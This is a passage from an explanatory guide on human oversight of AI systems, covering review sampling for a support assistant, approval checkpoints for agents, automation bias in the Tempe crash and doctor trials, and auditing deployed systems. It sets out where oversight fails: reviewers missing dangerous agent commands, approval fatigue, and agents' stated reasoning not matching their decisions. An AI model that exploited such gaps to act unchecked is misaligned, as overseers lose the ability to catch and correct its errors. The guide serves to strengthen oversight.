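The same reviewer, working the same hours, now stops about six times as much harm. But eight harmful replies a day still reach customers. If the firm's risk standard doesn't allow that, the firm has to hire more reviewers or stop the assistant from answering some kinds of complaint. It also has to decide what happens to the 1,760 replies that nobody reads. If it sends them, it should delete the promise that a person reviews every reply.

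The firm needs the 40 random replies to estimate how many harmful replies the software ranks too low, even though they contain a harmful one only about once in nine working days. After sixty days the reviewer will have read 2,400 random replies and should have found about seven harmful ones. From those seven, the firm can estimate that the software misses five harmful replies a day, though the true figure could be anywhere from two to eleven. The firm also learns little from the ranked replies about dangers it hasn't thought of, because somebody has to decide what the software looks for. If the ranking software runs on the same language model as the assistant, both may miss the same mistakes.

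Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method with a statistical guarantee for selecting which cases a person decides. The system produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Researchers found that in some tasks people were more accurate when they chose from such a set. The method is better suited to sorting complaints into categories than to writing replies to them. Even for sorting, a 99% guarantee would allow the correct category to be missing from 20 sets in 2,000.

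### Clauses for a policy

The arithmetic assumes that the reviewer works for eight hours without a break, which nobody can do attentively. If the firm limits careful reading to five hours a day, one person can check 150 replies, and it needs two people for the 240. Its policy for the complaint replies could then contain these clauses:

1. **Who.** The rota names two reviewers and a deputy for each day. None of them helped to build the assistant or has a target for the number of replies sent, and each has passed the proficiency test.
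2. **Information.** The reviewer sees the complaint, the reply, the account data that the assistant used, and the reason why the software selected the reply.
3. **Time and workload.** A reviewer checks at most 150 replies a day. If a reviewer is absent, selected replies wait in the queue, and the firm does not send them unread.
4. **Authority.** The reviewer can block or rewrite a reply without permission. If three harmful replies in one day have the same cause, the reviewer can switch the feature off, and only the head of risk can switch it on again.
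5. **Logging.** For each reply, the system records the draft, the reviewer's decision and the time they took. The reviewer picks a reason from a short list, whether they approve the reply or block it.

A firm can easily meet the clause on information formally by putting everything on the screen. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between information being available, the overseer noticing it, and the overseer interpreting it correctly. A payment deadline in the eleventh column of a table is available, but a tired reviewer may not notice it.

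Reviewers give a reason for approvals as well as blocks because requiring reports only for overrides could make oversight worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that staff may let a bad output through if they fear they can't explain an override well.

The override rate alone does not show what share of harmful replies the reviewers catch. Suppose they block 12 of the 240 replies they read each day. If a second person rereads the other 228 and finds three more harmful ones, the reviewers are catching 12 out of 15, or 80%. If the second person finds 48, the reviewers are catching only 20%. The override rate is 5% in both cases. A firm that wants to follow NIST's advice to track outcomes therefore needs a second person to reread some of the approved replies, perhaps a hundred a month.

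Gaube and colleagues offer a longer template for documenting oversight, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that filling it in exposed unclear responsibilities. They didn't test whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

A firm could adopt all five clauses and use them to defend a system it should never have built. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this objection to public policy. Green examined 41 policy documents and found that many limit decisions made solely by machines or require human discretion.

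The argument starts from the claim that governments accept faulty or controversial algorithms as long as a person remains involved. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consider a risk score from proprietary software at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. EU law partly prevents this. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. The city can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having a caseworker confirm each rejection. But the EU's data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation still has a reason to add a person who only confirms the machine's decisions.

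Green's second premise is that people cannot do the overseeing that the policies expect. Experiments on automation bias give this some support, and so does the workload. Green told the *Financial Times* in February 2025 that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School (2025), where Green is a professor. Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some studies, and that better conditions should help. They also acknowledge, citing Green, that training and showing confidence scores have not helped consistently.

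Most of the disagreement is about this premise. The example of the reviewer with 14 seconds per reply supports Green's position, and the example of the reviewer with two minutes and a well-chosen selection supports that of Sterz and colleagues. Neither example shows which kind of oversight organisations usually provide. Proper review costs more and looks the same from outside, so most organisations probably wouldn't choose it unless they were required to.

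If people can't oversee an algorithm effectively, the oversight requirement that made it acceptable gives no protection. Green argues that the requirement also does harm, because it creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame to the operator. Detroit's police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match by facial recognition software, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. That description was probably fair, but it drew attention away from the decision to use the software. Gaube and colleagues also warn that oversight can become symbolic and individual overseers can become scapegoats.

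Green concludes that governments should rely on institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirically that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval. Sterz and colleagues think that dismissing human oversight altogether would discard what is valuable in it along with its flaws. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Green would still permit human oversight supported by evidence.

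In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) wrote that technical standards should set criteria for testing whether oversight measures reduce risk, with people taking part in the tests where necessary. This covers Green's demand for evidence but not for a public vote. A private firm has no electorate, although the city council could vote on the benefits screener.

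A company can adopt the part of Green's argument that the replies don't refute by assuming that human oversight doesn't reduce risk until it has measured the reduction. During the screener's trial run, for example, the company could add 100 wrong rejections to the caseworkers' files. If the caseworkers catch 60, the company may reduce its estimate of wrongful rejections by 60%. If it skips the test, it has to meet its risk standard as though no caseworker reviewed the decisions.

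### Agents that act between checks

The overseers described so far judge one output at a time. An AI agent plans a task, uses other software to carry it out, and adjusts its plan as it goes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of such systems that they act much more often than people check them. An error or a manipulation can therefore persist through many steps before anyone sees it.

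The support firm might build an agent to save labour on house moves for the energy supplier. Each move takes the agent 40 steps, such as finding the contract, reading the meter data, closing the old account and refunding any credit. At 100 moves a day, that makes 4,000 steps. If approving each step took two minutes, the firm would need about 17 people working eight hours a day to approve them all.

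It could have a person check each move only at the end. If every step has an independent 0.5% chance of going wrong, the share of moves with at least one error by then is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%.

In practice the steps aren't independent. If the agent picks the wrong flat in step 3, the remaining 37 steps may all be consistent with that mistake and leave the neighbour without electricity. A reviewer at the end would see a record with no contradictions in it.

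A better rule is to require approval immediately before any action that is hard to undo. If only two of the 40 steps qualify (closing the account and sending the refund), reviewers would have 200 approvals a day, which would take 400 minutes. Two reviewers could do this within the five-hour limit. The firm has to write the list of such actions itself, because an agent that misjudges a step may also misjudge whether it can be reversed. The list also needs limits on totals, since a thousand small refunds can cost as much as one large one.

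Weaknesses remain when the process is checked against the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. A stop button gives a reviewer little power if the agent closes the account a second after deciding to. The reviewer may also lack knowledge because, as Syed and colleagues explain, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The reviewer should therefore see the address and meter number from the supplier's database beside the agent's account of what it did. People who approve similar requests all day become less attentive, a problem known as approval fatigue. The employee who started the task may also want it finished, which makes them a poor choice to approve its riskiest steps.

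Green wrote about government algorithms, but the argument is stronger for agents. The fewer of an agent's steps a person sees, the less their approval is worth, yet their name on it looks just as reassuring. The demand to justify a system before using it also suits agents well, if the firm applies it to each permission. The energy supplier should have to explain why its agent needs the power to close accounts when it could prepare the paperwork for a person instead.

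Software can also restrict what an agent can do even when nobody is paying attention, an approach that works better for an agent than for a risk score in a courtroom. According to Gaube and colleagues, real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact, and the systems may need such guardrails before deployment. For house moves, the supplier could cap the agent's refunds and delay each account closure by seven days. It would notify the address about to be cut off, giving the neighbour a week to object.

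## Failures between people and AI systems, and training staff to notice them

Caps and delays limit the damage an agent can do, but the energy supplier still depends on two reviewers who each check about 100 refunds and account closures a day. If the agent gets 1% of them wrong, each reviewer sees about one bad request a day among 99 good ones. After a month, they may approve the bad one too, even though they have the time, information and authority to refuse it. The weakness is then in the human-machine interface, meaning the screens, prompts, alerts and controls through which people and an AI system act on each other.

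### Seven failures and their signs

Reviewers who trust a system too much need different help from reviewers who trust it too little, so staff should learn to tell these failures apart.

| Failure | How it arises | What a colleague might see |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: following a system's output against the evidence | The output comes first, sounds certain and seems to rest on more data than the person has | An agent repeats the assistant's payment deadline to a customer who has just quoted a different one from the bill |
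| Complacency: checking too little because the system is usually right | Attention moves to work that seems to need it more | A reviewer's approval time falls from two minutes to ten seconds, though the cases are no easier |
| Unwarranted distrust: rejecting sound output | The person remembers one bad error, or can't see where an answer came from | One agent rewrites nearly every draft, and complaints about those replies rise |
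| Loss of skill | The system does the work and people stop practising it | During an outage, agents who used to calculate final bills have to ask how |
| Confusion about what the system is doing | The screen doesn't show who is in charge or what the system has already done | A customer gets no answer because the agent thought the assistant still had the conversation |
| Approval fatigue: no longer reading requests because there are so many | Nearly all the requests are harmless | Long runs of approvals, with hardly any refusals late in a shift |
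| Emotional reliance: depending on a chatbot for comfort or company | The chatbot is patient, agreeable and available at any hour | A customer with no order to ask about writes every night, and is upset when an update changes the assistant's tone |

Automation bias and complacency are easy to confuse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who distinguished the two but explained both by how people allocate their attention. A complacent reviewer at the energy supplier approves a closure without opening the contract, while a reviewer with automation bias opens it, sees a different flat number, and assumes the agent knows better. The supplier can tell which has happened if its software records which documents reviewers open. Approval fatigue looks like complacency in the logs, but it comes from the number of requests, so the supplier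 can reduce it by asking for fewer approvals.

Emotional reliance mostly affects customers, whom nobody supervises or trains. Experiments on reviewers measure accuracy, so they provide little evidence about this kind of reliance. A support agent who notices a lonely customer relying on the system can report the pattern and make sure a person answers the next message, but shouldn't try to diagnose the customer.

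These signs are only reasons to look more closely. Approval times also fall when reviewers get better at the job, and an agent who rewrites every draft may be the only one who has noticed that the drafts are bad. The firm can check by planting known errors and counting how many of them staff catch.

### The Tempe crash

Uber had recordings that showed its test drivers losing attention, but it rarely reviewed them. In 2018 its Advanced Technologies Group was testing a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. A driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what happened on the night of 18 March.

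The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour when Elaine Herzberg began pushing her bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, so it relied on the driver to intervene.

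The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and Herzberg died at the scene.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. An attentive driver, it found, would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. But it also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, and the car avoided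 it in 17, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the company "did not make safety the top priority", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). The board also listed Herzberg's impairment by drugs, her crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of the tests as factors.

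The NTSB ruled out the driver's experience and her knowledge of the automated system as factors, so more training on the system's limits would probably not have saved Herzberg. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time, which deals with the cause more directly. At the support firm, a log of approval times that nobody reads is the equivalent of the unwatched recordings.

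### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias can affect doctors even though they have to think about every case and don't have the long idle periods that a test driver may have.

Earlier evidence on people working with AI was mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as most oversight does. Newer medical trials fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

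*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that planted errors in AI recommendations to isolate the effect of bad advice. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, these recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

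Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points over all six cases. If the flawed advice did no harm in the three cases without errors, the loss in the three with errors was about 28 points.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to the tool's errors. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. The tool was also wrong half the time, which is an artificial error rate because people would soon stop using such a tool.

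*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with a more realistic error rate, in which 46 doctors in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

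The doctors were more likely to accept CORA's advice, good or bad, when they judged that a cited source supported it. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched in 77% of cases with perceived support and 34% without it. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases with perceived support and 23 of 25 without it. These last two groups are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign support at random, so doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that its sources supported it.

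The doctors might also have done better by always agreeing with CORA, which was right on 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions that three doctors each rated. But if a hospital removed the doctor for this reason, nobody would catch CORA's errors, including the kinds that don't come up in a set of exam questions.

A trial of AI for examining lung tissue had a much more reassuring result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a wrong AI output and reached a harmful wrong conclusion in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so the harm occurred in 10% of the cases where it could. A firm that copies the 0.2% into its own risk estimate assumes that its system is wrong as rarely as this one. It should instead estimate separately how often its system is wrong and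 how often people follow its wrong outputs.

### Distrust, and recommendations that discriminate

People can also reject advice they should have taken. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied both problems in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. One group had no AI, and another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of job or loan applicants, and earned more if the people they chose performed well.

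The participants followed both systems to the same limited extent. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the AI. The advice still changed the overall result. Without AI, the participants favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

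This explains why two official summaries seem to disagree, though both are consistent with the data. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that they had observed aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. That is a reasonable description of the individual choices, but a manager who saw staff overriding the AI nearly half the time could wrongly infer that they were also removing its discrimination.

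The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but they still followed it no less than the fair AI. In interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A course that only warns staff about bias therefore leaves out this guidance, which they need most.

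An American experiment on screening job applicants found much stronger imitation. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, which may explain the stronger imitation, since even a weak recommendation can decide between otherwise equal candidates.

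*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that doctors' scepticism, by contrast, often arose because they could not see how a language model had obtained its evidence. Showing the sources may reduce this scepticism, but CORA's sources also made wrong answers more persuasive. A firm that adds citations to win over sceptical staff should therefore measure how well staff resist wrong answers before and after adding them.

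### How often people approve a coding agent's requests

Programmers who use AI agents may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people examine a decision when it is infrequent and they can see what depends on it.

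Anthropic tested people's attention to permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

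Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own, so they may have been less careful than usual. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout.

The results also show that a tired person adds little behind an automated check. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, against 937 for auto mode alone. If the testers had spotted these commands as well as they spotted the others, they would have refused about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that errors that get past software can be harder for people to catch too. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

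By June 2026, nearly half of the users who worked from the command line had created a rule that let some commands run without the requests. The support firm could check its own programmers' settings for such rules, which is easier than checking whether the programmers are paying attention.

Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be a better use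 of their attention, though the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they stopped the dangerous actions.

### Loss of skill

A firm that relies on people to take over from an AI system needs them to stay able to do the work. The most discussed evidence that they may lose this ability is a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. According to The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures done before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of those done afterwards.

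The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. It persisted in an analysis that accounted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational and compared different patients at different times. Once AI is routine, doctors may work without it mainly for certain kinds of patient, who could have fewer adenomas to find. A commentary on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, drew the opposite conclusion in its title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

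The question is open, but a firm can guard against the danger with little effort. The support firm could switch off the assistant's suggestions for one hour a month and have agents calculate final bills themselves. This would give them practice, and the firm could track their error rate to see whether they were losing the skill.

### Training and changes to the interface

Evidence that training alone reduces automation bias is weak. The doctors in Pakistan had trained for 20 hours, and the Joint Research Centre's participants had received an explicit warning. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. The same article mentions British child welfare experts who did correct an algorithm's mistakes,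 perhaps because they had something a short course can't provide, such as long experience of similar families.

On-screen explanations are not a reliable remedy either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A more specific change to the screen worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating supplied by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the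 others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

All the doctors had been trained, so the gain was on top of any benefit from training. But the traffic light gave them a second opinion on which advice was bad, as well as a reminder to pay attention. It will help less when the other models make the same mistake, which is more likely with natural errors than with errors inserted by a researcher. The trial also doesn't show which cues mattered.

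The remedy should depend on the cause. If a reviewer doesn't know the energy supplier's payment rules, training can fix that and a traffic light probably can't. If they know the rules but have stopped reading the requests, the firm should send them fewer, or show the agent's proposed address beside the one in the contract. Confusion about who is handling a conversation is also mainly a design fault, and a clear label on the screen would correct it more reliably than training.

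Better AI can make people less attentive. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have more reason to delegate as an AI improves, so the best joint performance may require a lower-quality AI. Few firms would deliberately buy a worse model, but planted errors give reviewers something to find, which might provide some of the same benefit without harming customers.

### What NIST and Article 4 ask for

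In the playbook for its framework, NIST suggests continuing education on the law, the harms AI may cause, the organisation's policies and the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The training should suit each group, with different content for developers and operators than for legal, compliance or audit staff. It should cover both the technology and how people and organisations use it, and staff should formally acknowledge their responsibilities. NIST also asks organisations to document how they assess whether staff have the necessary skills.

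Article 4 of the AI Act, unlike NIST's guidance, is binding, and it applies to every provider and deployer, however risky their systems are. Since July 2026 it has required them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", not to guarantee a particular level of it. The measures must cover staff and others who operate or use AI on the company's behalf, which would include contractors who answer chats for the support firm. The company must consider these people's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people affected by the system.

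The European Union relaxed the duty because the stricter version did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. Under the article, the European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European AI Board, which advises on the Act, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. The company's own duty remains because the text still uses "shall", so a firm that does nothing is in breach.

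A firm could probably comply by showing everyone a suitable video each year, but that would not test whether a reviewer can find a wrong deadline. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to do more, because they have a separate duty to assign oversight to competent and trained people.

### A training programme by role

The support firm could set up the following programme, which gives each group practice on errors from its own work.

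| Role | Content | Practice on planted errors | Proficiency test | Refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How defaults, prompts and screens cause the seven failures | Watch five reviewers use a test version that contains ten errors | Identify the failure in four of five recorded sessions and propose a change to the screen | Yearly, and before any major redesign |
| Reviewers | Payment rules, the system's known weaknesses, and when to override it | Two errors a week in the normal queue | Find eight of ten harmful replies among fifty, and block at most three harmless ones | Every three months, and after each change of model |
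| Support staff | Who is handling a conversation, signs of emotional reliance, and how to record an unexpected use | Ten recorded handovers, three of which contain a false statement by the assistant | Find all three, and calculate five bills without AI | Every six months |
| Managers | How to read approval times and catch rates, and how targets encourage hasty approval | A month of logs in which one team's checking has declined | Find the decline and choose a remedy that fits its cause | Yearly |

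The intervals are guesses, and the firm should shorten them if scores fall between tests. It should also ensure that approving a planted error has no effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that its testers saw. Staff should know that the firm plants errors, but not where, and should see the right answer soon after each decision. The Joint Research Centre's participants complained that without feedback they couldn't judge their own performance or the AI's.

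Ten harmful replies are too few for a reliable test. A reviewer who catches 60% of them in the long run would pass about one time in six, and one who catches 80% would fail about one time in three. If the firm adds the 26 errors planted in a reviewer's queue over three months, it can estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 13 points. It should use this larger sample before removing anyone from the rota.

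The training needs a test too. Suppose the city has 20 caseworkers who will use the benefits screener. It could choose ten at random to train in January, train the other ten in April, and in March plant 20 wrong recommendations in each person's files. With 200 errors in each group, the city would probably detect an increase in the share caught from 60% to 75%, but probably not an increase from 60% to 65%. If the trained group did no better, the city could change the screen so that caseworkers record their own view before they see the recommendation, and test that change in the same way.

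## Unanticipated risks: comparing intended with actual performance

Planted errors test whether reviewers can find mistakes that the firm's staff have already imagined. Nobody at the support firm could have planted an error about food supplements and medication, because they didn't expect customers to ask about them. To find problems like that, the firm has to compare what it intended the assistant to do with what the assistant does once customers use it.

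### Four kinds of risk

A firm faces four overlapping kinds of risk: known, foreseeable, emergent and unanticipated. Known risks are those the firm identified before release, and foreseeable risks are those a competent firm would have identified. Emergent risks cannot be traced to a single faulty part.

| Kind | Clear case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The assistant misstates the deadline for an overdue bill | The model's developer warns of trouble with dates in its documentation, which nobody at the firm has read |
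| Foreseeable | Customers claim refunds for parcels that arrived | Customers ask about medication, after a shop that sells food supplements has signed up |
| Unanticipated | Someone uses the order lookup to find out where a former partner now lives | An engineer mentioned the problem over lunch, and nobody wrote it down |
| Emergent | The assistant rightly says that a bill is due on Friday, the customer pays on Friday, and the bank takes two days to transfer the money | Two programs write dates in a different order, so 4 March becomes 3 April |

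The borderline cases need different fixes. The firm should treat the unread warning as a known risk, because it had the information and failed to use it. The medication questions were unanticipated but foreseeable, so the firm needs to think harder about each new customer before signing. In the lunch case, somebody did think of the problem but had nowhere to report it. The mixed-up dates look emergent, but if the firm has a rule about date order, one of the programs breaks it and an ordinary test would find the fault.

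### The intended purpose as the baseline

To spot a departure, people need to know what the system was meant to do. The firm might write that the assistant answers adult customers' questions about their own orders, bills and refunds, and passes questions about disconnection to a person. If it wrote only that the assistant "helps customers", every use would count as intended. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies also start from a clear statement of purpose, and suggest that a bank analyse a model further and review its controls before extending it to a new use.

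Practice can depart from the written purpose in several ways:

- **New users.** The energy supplier puts the chat window on its page for carers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, quote a participant who said that it "changes the stakes" whether children or doctors are using a system.
- **New uses.** Customers ask the old assistant something different.
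- **Changed inputs.** The supplier redesigns its bills, and the assistant misreads the new layout. In medicine, *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment and the mix of patients, and adds that most clinical AI tools in use never get a systematic second evaluation.
- **A changed model.** The frontier developer updates the language model, and the assistant behaves differently although the firm has changed nothing.
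- **Changed behaviour around the system.** A shop closes its telephone line because the assistant works so well, and customers with complicated problems now have only the chat window.

### An audit of 1,000 conversations

Suppose the assistant made errors in 2% of its test conversations. Three months after release, a reviewer audits 1,000 of the energy supplier's 20,000 monthly conversations, chosen at random, and finds 34 errors. At the tested rate the reviewer would expect 20, with a standard error of

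√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4.

The audit's error count is therefore (34 − 20) / 4.4 ≈ 3.2 standard errors above the expected 20. If the true rate were still 2%, only about one in 400 audits of this size would find 34 or more errors. This calculation treats the 2% as exact, which is reasonable if the firm ran tens of thousands of test conversations. If it ran only 1,000, the gap shrinks to 1.9 standard errors and could plausibly be due to chance.

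A manager who stopped here would probably decide that the assistant had got worse, and ask the engineers to undo the last update. The reviewer instead sorts the conversations by whether they fit the intended purpose:

| | Conversations | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended questions | 850 | 16 | 1.9% |
| Questions about state benefits | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| All | 1,000 | 34 | 3.4% |

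The system's use has changed because customers who can't pay their bills have started asking whether they qualify for help with heating costs. The system itself has not worsened, so undoing the update would have achieved nothing.

A reviewer who splits a disappointing sample in enough ways will eventually find a group with a high error rate by chance, so they should check how far this group's rate is from the tested one. At the tested rate, 150 conversations would contain 3 errors. This group had 18, almost nine standard errors more, which wouldn't happen by chance even in a search through dozens of groupings. The supplier's system handles roughly 3,000 benefits questions a month, so the group's error rate implies 360 wrong answers a month, though with a sample of 150 the true number could be anywhere from about 230 to 550.

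If 30 of the 34 errors had been on intended questions, the error rate on those questions would have been 3.5%, and the engineers would have had good reason to look for a fault. A normal total can mislead too. If an update had cut the errors on intended questions from 16 to 2, the audit would have found the expected 20 errors, and nobody would have looked further.

### NIST's items 3.1 to 3.3

The audit shows that 12% of the benefits answers are wrong, but not whether customers would be better off if the system didn't answer benefits questions. An organisation following item 3.1 of NIST's *Measure*, the measurement part of its playbook, compares its system with simpler models, human performance and other manual benchmarks. For benefits questions, the simpler system might be a fixed message with a link to the government's calculator.

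NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that human baselines are difficult to systematise because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. Suppose that, out of 100 benefits questions, the supplier's human agents answer 70 correctly and 4 wrongly, and refer 26 customers to an advice centre. The AI assistant answers 88 correctly and 12 wrongly, and refers nobody. It gives 18 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than 2.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That seems unlikely when a wrong answer leads a family to conclude that it has no claim. The firm should train the assistant to refer people before comparing the two again.

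NIST also suggests comparing feedback from users and communities with internal measures of performance. The two will rarely agree, and the firm should investigate where they differ. If the assistant's test scores are steady while ratings from customers over 70 fall, the tests probably don't measure something that older customers need.

Another suggested measure is how quickly and how well an organisation responds to errors. The response time depends on whether it is counted from when the error first occurred or from when it was found. If the first customer asked about benefits on 1 March, the reviewer found the problem on 20 May and the engineers fixed it on 22 May, a support dashboard would show a response time of two days, although customers had received wrong answers for 82 days.

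Item 3.2 covers risks that have no good metric, such as a lonely customer's reliance on the assistant. NIST lists several substitutes, including ways for people to have faulty outputs corrected, research with users, and payments to outsiders who report faults. It also asks the organisation to name who tracks these risks. Unmeasured risks tend to be left out of the monthly report, as though they were small, but NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk does not show whether it is high or low.

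Under item 3.3, people can report problems and appeal against outcomes, and the organisation includes the results in its metrics. It should also find out how many people know they can appeal. Suppose the assistant refuses 1,000 refunds, 30 customers appeal and 20 of them win. This could mean that two-thirds of all refusals were wrong, or that customers appeal mainly when they have a strong case. The organisation can check which is true by having someone review 50 refusals that nobody appealed.

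None of these items includes a threshold. The experts Rao and colleagues consulted asked for more guidance on where to set baselines and how large a deviation should trigger action. In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for building one's own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026), but the firm still has to choose its own limits.

### Comparing outputs with outcomes

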